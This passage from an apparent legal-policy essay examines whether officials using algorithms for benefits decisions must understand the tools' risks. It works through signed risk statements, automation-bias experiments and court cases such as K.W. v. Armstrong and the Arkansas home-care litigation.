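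Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Courts have therefore not yet been able to decide how much an overseer must know to be competent.

### From advice to a dossier

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that studies how federal agencies work and recommends improvements. Its Statement 20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), warned that staff who rely on a tool by reflex may in practice hand their discretion to its designer. It advised agencies to make sure the right officials have "the knowledge and power to be accountable" when AI makes or informs a decision.

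An official needs both to know a tool's risks and to have the power to act on them. A caseworker who knows that the model undercounts night-time help can do little if she is not allowed to change the figure. But the statement is only advice. Agencies decide which officials are appropriate and how much they should know, and they face no sanction for ignoring the statement.

*Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, a 2021 Knight Institute essay by Wendy Wagner and Martin Murillo, is about models that support environmental and health rules. Wagner and Murillo propose that agencies write a provenance statement for each tool. The statement would document every significant choice in the tool's development and use, from the decision to use AI at all to the selection of data. The agency would identify everyone who contributed to or reviewed each step, and could disclose their conflicts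 of interest, much as scientific journals do. The President could require these statements by executive order, Congress could require them by law, or agencies could adopt them on their own.

A provenance statement for the home-care model would show that a particular engineer chose the low weight for night-time help and that nobody who had worked with disabled people reviewed that choice. This would help with the problem of many hands, because it would record individual contributions while people still remember them. But a history of the model could be complete even if no official had decided that its risks were acceptable.

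Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a fuller document with legal consequences, a Model and System Dossier that an agency would compile whenever it adopted a new AI system to rely on in rulemaking or adjudication. The dossier would cover the system's role, its data, its performance for different groups, the attempts to make it fail, the plan for monitoring it and any secrecy the vendor insists on. It would also identify who owns the system, who can authorise changes and who reviews its performance. The agency would have to record whether staff use their power to overrule the system. If testers found a weakness that nobody could fix, the agency would have to explain why it went ahead.

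The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so a claimant could challenge the decision by pointing to an inadequate test or a known fault the agency had ignored. The amount of detail required would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more detail than one that sorts the post.

Caputo also deals with tools that change after approval. A "material model change" would be one that significantly alters outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the people affected. The vendor's update would count if it cut the average award by three hours, or if it left the average alone but halved the weight given to night-time help. After a material change, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. If the update in substance rewrote the standard for awarding care, the agency would have to follow the procedure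 for amending a rule. Caputo leaves the boundary between these two situations vague, and agencies and claimants would surely dispute it.

Caputo calls the incentive to comply "deference to audit". If an independent auditor confirmed that an agency had met set standards for testing and documentation, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical judges.

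Such a presumption is only as reliable as the audit behind it. The pneumonia model, for instance, would have passed an audit that checked only its accuracy, despite what it had probably learned about asthma. An audit of the whole system also cannot establish whether this woman needs 30 hours or 50.

Caputo is wary of making agencies explain individual AI-assisted decisions, because they may invent a plausible explanation for an output whose real causes they do not know. This criticism is fair when the explanation is about the model, but Citron's requirement mostly avoids it because the hearing officer has to explain why she relied on the output, which she can know. Caputo accepts something similar for the highest-stakes decisions, where the official would have to give reasons rather than just click to approve. The two proposals can therefore work together, with an audit of the model and a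 written reason for the decision on hours.

### Three versions of a clause

These proposals differ mainly in whether the law requires knowledge, a signature or a file. The difference is easier to see in an illustrative clause for the home-care department. A legislature that wanted the official to have the knowledge itself could write:

> Before the department relies on an automated tool to cut or refuse a person's care, the programme director must understand the tool's material risks and limits.

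If it wanted a signature, it could write:

Before the department relies on an automated tool to cut or refuse a person's care, the programme director must sign and publish a statement. The statement must give the tool's measured error rates, the groups nobody has tested it on, the safeguards the department will apply, and the director's reasons for relying on the tool despite its risks. The director must sign a new statement after any material change to the tool. A new director must sign within 30 days of taking office.

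And if it wanted a file:

> The department must keep a current record of the purpose, tests, known errors, changes and safeguards of every automated tool it relies on to cut or refuse a person's care.

Each version could end with the same consequence: "A cut that breaches this section has no effect until the department complies." The woman would keep her 50 hours in the meantime.

The requirement to understand resembles New York's definition of a reviewer. Its advantage is that a director who understands the risks may act on them, whereas she could sign a form or keep a file without understanding them. But a court would need evidence of what the director knew. Under the presumption of regularity, it would start by assuming that she had done her duty and understood the tool, and the 1941 *Morgan* ruling would make it hard for the woman's lawyer to question the director. The clause would also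 leave nothing in writing for the next director. An auditor or a legislative committee could enforce it better than a court, because they can ask the current director how often the model is wrong.

Judges can check whether the signed statement contains the required items, whether its figures match the test results and whether the department applied the safeguards. They do not have to decide what was in the director's mind. The weakness is that she can sign a statement she has not understood.

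The duty to keep a file is the easiest to meet and to check. The file remains when staff change, and outside experts can examine it. But the duty applies to the department and doesn't require any official to read the file.

The signed statement is the best of the three options, but it needs the file behind it because the director's error rate must have a source. Also requiring her to truly understand the tool would gain little in court. Another drawback to weigh is how much evidence each version would open to a claimant's lawyers.

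### The statement for the home-care model

Here is how the programme director might complete her statement. All the figures are invented.

> I am the department's programme director for home care. I have decided that caseworkers may rely on version 4 of the hours model when they set a client's weekly hours. In March, experienced nurses assessed 500 of our clients without seeing the model's figures. The model's figure was more than five hours too low for 60 clients (12%) and more than five hours too high for 35 (7%). I am relying on the model despite these errors because caseworkers who assessed the same 500 clients without it set weekly hours more than five hours too low for 90 of them (18%). Nobody has tested the model on people who lost the help of a family carer in the past year. We left them out of the trial because their needs were still changing, and a nurse will set their hours without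 using the model. For all other clients, a cut of more than five hours will take effect only after a caseworker who has visited the client explains in writing why fewer hours are enough. Nurses will reassess 200 clients every quarter. If the model's figure is more than five hours too low for over 36 of them, I will suspend it.

With an error rate of 12%, the model will propose far too few hours for about 1,200 people a year if the department reassesses 10,000. The true number could easily be 900 or 1,500, because a trial of 500 people leaves a margin of about three percentage points either way. Caseworkers without the model would make the same error for about 1,800 people, so the director has a respectable reason for using it. She has set the limit for suspending it at an error rate of 18%, the point where it does no better than her own staff.

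The statement would help the woman more than an explanation of the model's weights. If the daughter who helped her moved away within the past year, a nurse should have set the woman's hours without the model, and the department broke its promise by sending the letter. If the daughter left earlier, a caseworker still had to justify the 20-hour cut in writing. The woman can show either failure with a few dates and documents, without hiring an expert.

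Yet an honest statement could still leave out the mistake that hurt her. Nobody in this example has compared the model's errors for people who need help at night with its errors for everyone else. The director can list only the untested groups that someone has thought of, so the nurses' quarterly checks matter as much as the list.

The clause asks for measured rates and untested groups because a statement of risks can be true and still be of no use to the director's caseworkers. If the clause required only "a statement of risks", she could write that the model may produce inaccurate results in some circumstances and that staff should use their professional judgement.

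### Would signing become a routine?

Officials sign many documents, and a statement of a tool's risks could soon become a formality. An assistant or a language model could draft it, and the director could sign it with little thought. Citron's requirement is even more likely to become a formality, because a hearing officer must explain her reliance on the tool in every case and will probably use a standard paragraph after a few hundred appeals.

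A legislature can reduce the problem by asking for fewer signatures. If the director signs once for each version of the model, perhaps twice a year, she can reasonably spend a day on each one. She also makes specific promises that other people can check. If the quarterly reassessments never happen, an auditor will find out whether or not she read what she signed.

Caputo suggests looking at how the officials who handle individual cases behave. An agency can count how often each official overrules the tool and audit a random sample of approvals. An official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them is not reviewing them. These measures can mislead, because an official may rarely overrule a tool that is usually right, and one who knows about the count may change a few figures for show. Caputo notes that overruling a tool at random is also a sign that nobody is really reviewing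 it. The counts can help an agency decide whom to talk to, but it would need experiments to find out whether officials who know the risks then catch the errors.

### Can a generalist judge a model?

The programme director may have trained in social work or public administration. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for judging a model that its own designers may not fully understand, and pointless if she will only repeat what the vendor told her.

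*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) sets out recommendations drawn up after a workshop of officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. It recommends that everyone from the agency head to the caseworker understand a system's benefits, limits and risks "at a level appropriate to their roles". A director would need to know the system's error rate and which groups it has not been tested on, while a caseworker would need to know which clients' figures to doubt. The paper also recommends a central federal programme to give staff who decide appeals special training in identifying the risks of automated systems. Such training has a precedent in the workshops on scientific method that, as Citron points out, helped federal judges assess expert evidence.

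Much of what agencies have failed to find out required no technical skill to learn. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the public bodies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success. In the *Loomis* case, the US government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that it was unclear how COMPAS took account of gender. An official without technical training could have asked the vendor about that before the state bought the program.

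A generalist will have more trouble telling whether a test was any good. If the vendor had picked the 500 clients and left out the complicated cases, the director might not have noticed. She needs someone independent to check the evidence before she signs, like the internal reviewer that OMB requires for high-impact models. A small department may have nobody suitable. Wagner and Murillo propose a central office of federal experts that would help agencies and might certify important tools, and a state could set up something similar. The director would still have to decide whether 12% was acceptable, a policy question she is qualified to answer.

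### Would the duty keep out useful tools?

Wagner and Murillo make this objection most strongly. They want agencies to document their tools thoroughly, but they oppose a general legal requirement to follow best practice, because each new requirement gives a well-funded opponent something else to sue over. Fixed rules may also suit some tools badly or go out of date. Agencies already have a reason to avoid models, because a court can strike down a rule based on a flawed model but usually cannot review a decision to do nothing. Wagner and Murillo cite a study for ACUS that found 157 AI projects across the government, only one of them at the Environmental Protection Agency.

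That count is old. Agencies now report thousands of uses of AI, so fear of litigation has not stopped them from adopting it, but it may still affect which tools they choose. A chatbot that summarises emails carries little legal risk, whereas a model that identifies dangerous chemicals will attract a lawsuit from the companies that make them.

Wagner and Murillo would reward good practice instead. An agency that could show it had developed a tool openly, with real involvement from experts and the public, would face a much gentler standard of review, under which a court might intervene only if the analysis was "manifestly erroneous". Caputo's deference to audit works in a similar way. Rewarding good practice avoids punishing an agency for a minor gap in its paperwork, but the woman would find it harder to challenge her 30 hours because the department had followed a good process, even if that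 process had missed the fault that affected her. That trade-off may be fair for a rule on chemicals, with large companies on the other side, but it is a poor one for someone who cannot get out of bed and has no lawyer.

For decisions about individuals, a better answer is to keep the duty narrow and require the director to compare the tool with the alternative. As worded, New York's law instead required an agency that found biased outcomes to stop using the system, even if the staff it replaced had been more biased. A manager who suspected a small bias would have had a reason not to look hard for it. In the home-care statement, the director can admit to a 12% error rate because she can compare it with the 18% rate for caseworkers alone.

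The official may still hesitate to adopt the model. If it fails, her signature is on the statement, but if she rejects it, nobody will blame her for the people her caseworkers shortchange as a result. The clause could correct some of this imbalance by requiring her to publish her reasons whenever she rejects a tool that outperformed her staff in a trial.

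## Do officials who are told of a tool's risks catch its errors?

Even if the programme director published the home-care model's 12% error rate and every caseworker read it, the woman's hours might still fall to 30. A duty to recognise a tool's risks protects her only if people who know about those risks catch the tool's errors. An experiment can test whether a warning changes how much people rely on the tool, whether it makes their decisions more accurate overall, or whether it helps when the tool is wrong. The woman's case depends on the third measure, and a warning can succeed on one measure but fail on another.

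### Automation bias and selective adherence

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82% and 46% right. This benefit from experience is more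 encouraging than Zerilli's finding that experts are as prone to the bias as novices. But even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong.

Experiments on government decisions have found less automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three from the Netherlands in 2023. In the first, 605 people made a decision about teachers after seeing a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias, though they may have trusted both too much.

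The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result but revealed a different bias. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an often negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches one's prejudice. The effect was about as strong for human advice as for the algorithm's.

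Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither bias. The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, it had the effect that a legal duty to recognise risks is meant to have. But they had no comparison group of civil servants who hadn't heard of the scandal, so they couldn't test this explanation.

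Dutch police officers were also selective in an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). They used a mock system for predicting crime and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these will correct a faulty tool when their intuition is sound, but they will also disregard a fair tool when it contradicts their prejudices. In the home-care department, a caseworker who has seen the hoist over the bed will probably doubt the figure of 30 hours, while one who thinks that clients exaggerate may believe it.

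### Green's review of human oversight policies

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the result. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, and others stress that officials may depart from its advice. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

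Green first concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk assessment tools, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Telling such judges to trust the tool less would not obviously improve their decisions.

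Green also concludes that human oversight policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a bad tool look safe to adopt and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required COMPAS scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool, much like the warnings that a duty to recognise risks would produce. Green objects that the court also praised risk assessments as reliable, so a judge is told both that the score is accurate and that it may be wrong or biased. Neither message helps the judge decide whether to believe a particular defendant's score.

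Green also thinks that better training has limited benefits. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is convincing when the official has only the information the tool uses, but weaker when a caseworker knows something missing from the tool's data, such as that a client's daughter has moved away. Green acknowledges one evaluation, of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

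Green therefore proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it must publish evidence that its staff can oversee the tool in the way it plans, and obtain public approval. The home-care director would then have to test how well her caseworkers oversee the model, as well as the model itself.

### How people respond when current AI is wrong

Most of the research in Green's review predates chatbots. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. They work with the same rules as the officials who decide claims, but do not decide claims themselves. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the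 suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time.

Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with the best chatbots answered 76% correctly. Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions on the 35 questions where at least some participants received one. Without help, caseworkers got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it by about 18 percentage points, to roughly the level of random guessing. On the easy questions, incorrect suggestions lowered accuracy from 75% to 30%, which suggests that many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have found on their own. But only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

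The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it was came to 0.04, which is practically zero. They also ignored a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, when they would have scored 100% by copying it.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports slightly better judgement among community health workers in India, who followed 85% of a chatbot's correct answers and 59% of its incorrect ones on straightforward questions. Caseworkers will keep encountering wrong answers for now, since even the leading model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5, scored only about 77% on its food stamp questions.

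### Testing training, warnings and explanations

Gosciak and colleagues did not warn anyone about the chatbot. The closest evidence on training comes from a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. After statistical adjustment, those doctors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the doctors who received sound advice.

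The score covers all six patients, but the advice was faulty for only three, so the loss on those three was probably larger than the overall loss. Faulty advice remained a large problem even after 20 hours of training. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether the warning was general, described the AI's accuracy for a type of case, or applied to a single output. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 online workers answered law school admission questions and estimated quantities in pictures. One group saw a disclaimer about relying on a language model's advice. Others saw uncertain passages of the advice highlighted or had to work out the answer it implied. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did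 not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model, so accuracy improved little.

Telling people where a tool fails seems more promising than telling them only that it makes mistakes. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested this in 2023 on 225 people who used AI to spot fake reviews and to classify satellite images and birds. Participants who learned how the AI performed on particular kinds of case could make more accurate decisions, partly because they recognised more of its failures. They were not officials, and the tools were simpler than today's. Still, the result favours a statement that names the groups on which a tool has not been tested.

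A warning can also be about an individual case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave six cases to 72 doctors trained in AI, with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

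This is the best evidence that a warning can make users of a current system more accurate. However, the doctors saw the general figure and the traffic light together, so we cannot tell which of them helped. The main result also combines all six cases, so some of the gain could have come from doctors trusting good advice more, which would not help someone whose case the tool got wrong. If most of the gain came from the traffic light, a legal duty to know the tool's average error rate would not cover the information that helped most.

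Explanations have mixed effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

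*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that, of the explanation formats tested with 101 American radiologists, step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, but the caseworker has less to check if the model's explanation for 30 hours is a mobility score.

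Having something to compare the output with also helped a social worker in Britain catch an error. According to an interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), she asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and noticed that the summary was about something completely different. If she hadn't read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. The story is second-hand, and nobody knows how many summaries other social workers left unread.

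A warning only helps if it reaches the official using the tool. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that front-line workers use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for it. It recommends passing on guidance through supervisors and in the tools. A caseworker is more likely to notice a warning beside the figure of 30 hours, such as "not tested on clients who recently lost a family carer", than one on the department's website.

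### When more overrides lower accuracy

Counting how often caseworkers overrule the model, as Caputo suggests, would not show a department whether a warning had worked. An invented example based on the director's trial of 500 clients shows why. A figure counts as wrong if it was more than five hours out, which makes 95 wrong and 405 right. The example also assumes that caseworkers' changes always correct wrong figures and always make right ones wrong.

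The department then warns its caseworkers that the model is often wrong, and they start changing far more figures.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Figures changed | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong figures corrected | 12 of 95 | 40 of 95 |
| Right figures spoiled | 8 of 405 | 60 of 405 |
| Right decisions in the end | 409 (82%) | 385 (77%) |

After the warning, caseworkers rely on the model much less and catch more than three times as many of its errors. Yet they make 24 fewer right decisions, because only 28 of the 80 extra changes correct a mistake and the other 52 create one. The warning would raise total accuracy only if more than half of the extra changes were to wrong figures, which gets harder as the model improves. If caseworkers changed figures at random, they would pick a wrong one 19% of the time with this model, but only 5% of the time with a model that is right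 95% of the time.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Someone who gets ten hours too few may go without a meal or a wash, whereas ten hours too many mostly costs the department money. If the caseworkers spoiled those 60 figures by adding hours, the department might reasonably accept the trade. This is a reason to focus caseworkers' attention on large cuts, as the director's statement does by requiring written reasons for them. A department should also report the two kinds of error separately.

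### Deciding some cases without the tool

The director's trial compared the model alone with caseworkers alone. It did not measure how well caseworkers do after seeing the model's figure, which is how the department uses the model. Gosciak and colleagues could measure the equivalent for a chatbot because some of their caseworkers worked without it. An agency that gives a tool to all its staff loses that comparison.

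Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts a tool, it sets aside a random share of new cases for staff to decide without it, then compares the results with those of the assisted cases. The Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, the program that flags errors in its judges' draft decisions, for a random set of disability cases. Random selection would avoid a problem with the agency's earlier comparison of branches that chose to use its tool for grouping similar cases and branches that refused. Any better results in the willing branches might have come from more enthusiastic managers rather than from the tool.

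This method could expose errors that no single official would notice. Suppose the home-care department reassesses 10,000 people a year, randomly chooses 1,000 of them to be assessed without the model, and finds that 15% of each group need help at night. It can then compare 150 such clients assessed without the model to 1,350 assessed with it. If those assessed with the model receive five hours a week less on average, the model is almost certainly the reason, because awards that typically vary by about 12 hours either side of the average would rarely produce a gap of more than two hours by chance. A caseworker with 40 clients might have six who need help at night, all with different needs, and could hardly detect a five-hour shortfall among them.

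The comparison would not prove the model wrong, since the caseworkers might have been too generous. Nurses could settle that by reassessing some clients from both groups. If caseworkers and the model both undervalued night-time help, the comparison might show no gap. The department could also miss an error that affects only a few people, or one that affects a group it does not record, such as clients whose family carer has left.

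Engstrom and Ho add that working with a tool may change how staff decide without it. A judge who is used to Insight might look only for the errors that Insight flags, so Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who had long experience before the tool arrived. Staff who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard on the cases without the tool, while those who like the tool might put in less effort. Having teams review these cases would make it harder for staff to vary their effort in this way.

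The comparison could also harm people in the comparison group. If error rates matched those in the director's trial and caseworkers normally accepted the model's figure, assessing 1,000 clients without the model would leave about 60 more of them with far too few hours, unless a nurse checked those cases soon afterwards. But the department cannot know how much the tool helps in practice until it makes the comparison.

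Congress could require benchmarking or tell courts to defer more to agencies that do it. The President could order it, and courts could treat a decision as arbitrary if the agency had not done it. Agencies could start on their own, but Engstrom and Ho doubt that many will, because agencies have more reason to advertise a tool's successes than to look for its failures. A legislature that adopted the signed statement could require it to include the comparison, so that the director had to publish how often her caseworkers made errors when using the model.

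## What have courts done when officials could not explain the software?

The signed statement and the comparison group are only proposals, so the woman whose hours fell cannot rely on them in court. She would have to sue under existing law, as people with similar cuts did in Idaho and Arkansas. Courts there and elsewhere have ruled against agencies whose officials could not explain their software or had never tested it. How much these rulings would help her depends on whether the courts objected to the officials' ignorance or to something else.

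### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Each year an assessor visits, fills in a six-page form and enters the answers into software called the budget tool, which calculates the most the state will spend on each person. For one woman, the tool started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her limit.

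The department cut many budgets in 2011. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants, officials called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula. A federal judge blocked the cuts because the department's notices did not explain them. The department appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left the block in place.

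By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled on the tool itself in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Derrick Snow, the department's principal research analyst, had explained under oath how the department built it. His testimony badly hurt the department's case. The department had started with 3,512 people's records, the judge noted, and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Another 643 had ID numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record gave a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use 733 records, about a fifth of the original total.

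The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a sample. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. A programme manager had estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the tool gave them, while Snow had put the figure at up to 10%. The department used to let staff reconsider the tool's figure, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. People with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a second look, so 62% is not the tool's overall error rate.

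Nobody knew the true error rate, because the department had never checked how many people received too little. It knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. The programme manager testified that the department had intended to test the tool regularly, but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. The advice may have been sensible for a defendant, but it kept the department from learning enough about its own tool for years.

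Appeals were unlikely to correct the errors. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which had no written definition, and could refuse without giving reasons. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. Some of the assessor's scores came from a copyrighted booklet that the department would not let people use as evidence, though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator said most of her clients could not read the notice.

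The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. This violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away someone's property. He ordered the department to produce plans for improving the tool, testing it regularly, defining "health and safety" and finding each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also required the department to let people challenge the booklet's scores on appeal.

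The department would have lost this case even if an official could have explained every dollar in the formula, because the formula came from bad data. The department didn't know how often the tool was wrong and had no good way to correct it. *K.W.* is therefore a useful precedent for requiring agencies to validate tools that decide individual cases. The court did not require the tool to be perfect, so an error rate like the 12% in the home-care director's statement might be acceptable if the department kept testing the tool and offered a proper appeal.

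The claimants had to do much of the investigating themselves. The court awarded their lawyers about $400,000 for four years of work, which included working out how the tool operated. Under a partial settlement, the department agreed to let the public inspect its formulas. But the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state had still not introduced a fair system by 2024, so the court appointed a special master that year to speed things up.

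### Arkansas's home-care hours

The Arkansas case is closer to the home-care example. Nurses decided how many hours of help disabled people received until January 2016, when the state began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups instead. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency had approved the state's new care programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The algorithm set the hours of about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). Those who sued alleged that it had cut their hours by an average of 43% (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017, Justia).

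Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, treat Arkansas as a leading example of officials not understanding their own software. They write that agency officials admitted not knowing how the system worked, and that its designers and vendors could not or would not explain it. The agency and its partners also admitted in court that they had missed errors the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. In one case, the system reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems".

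However, these admissions did not decide *Ledgerwood*, where the state court was dealing with a different issue. Calo and Citron take the admissions from an interview with the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, and from the transcript of a separate 2016 federal trial. The transcript is good evidence of what people knew. The story about the amputee comes from a memo by De Liban.

Seven disabled people brought the state case in January 2017. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight Against Secretive Medicaid* (2017) describes their argument that the department had hidden the algorithm from public input, in breach of the state's administrative procedure law. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, thought they would probably win and issued a temporary order in their favour, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that November. In May 2018 Griffen ruled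 that the department had not given adequate public notice. He barred it from using the algorithm until it properly adopted rules for doing so, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

The department could comply with that order without learning anything about the software. Within days it proposed an emergency rule allowing the algorithm, and a council of legislators approved it. The Associated Press reported that Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. Two justices dissented, complaining that the department had got around Griffen's ruling by "running to the legislature", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

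The ruling therefore depended on public notice. By giving notice, the department could have met Griffen's objection whether or not its officials understood the algorithm, and without notice it would have lost either way. The ruling also did not establish that the algorithm was bad, and Calo and Citron note that officials in New York went on using it.

Public notice can still expose bad software. If the department had published the algorithm's categories and invited comments, an amputee or a nurse might have asked what counted as a foot problem. But this works only if the department publishes enough detail for people to notice such problems and has someone who understands the comments.

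### Houston's teacher scores

Calo and Citron place Arkansas in a wider pattern that includes Michigan's unemployment system and the scoring of teachers in Texas. The best-known Texas case is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The Houston school district used EVAAS, a program it had bought from the software company SAS, to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The district relied on these scores when deciding whom to dismiss.

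Nobody at the district could confirm that a score was right. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets, and the district did not audit the results. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too.

A federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial because teachers with a protected right to their jobs needed a meaningful way to check the scores that could get them dismissed, and they had none. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, reasoning that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy of using it for dismissals. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

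The judge was concerned with what the teachers could find out. Even if a district official had privately understood EVAAS, the teachers still could not have checked their scores. The woman in the home-care case could make the same argument if the vendor refused to reveal how the model weighs night-time help.

The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way to judge them, holding that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, even ones that work only marginally well. This is hard to reconcile with the Idaho ruling, in which the tool's unreliability was itself a violation. One difference is that the Idaho judge treated unreliability as a problem of fair procedure, where a high risk of error counts heavily against the agency. A claimant with evidence of a tool's errors would therefore do better to argue that the agency needs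 safeguards against those errors than to argue that the tool is irrational.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The dispute over humanities grants in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* has produced an unusually detailed public account of officials using a chatbot. McMahon (2026) drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The 27 documents that the government first produced as the administrative record contained none of the evidence about ChatGPT. That evidence emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller record and allowed discovery.

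The endowment's own staff had marked some grants as unrelated to DEI. To find more grants to cancel among these, Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE staff members, put the question about DEI to ChatGPT. Each answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

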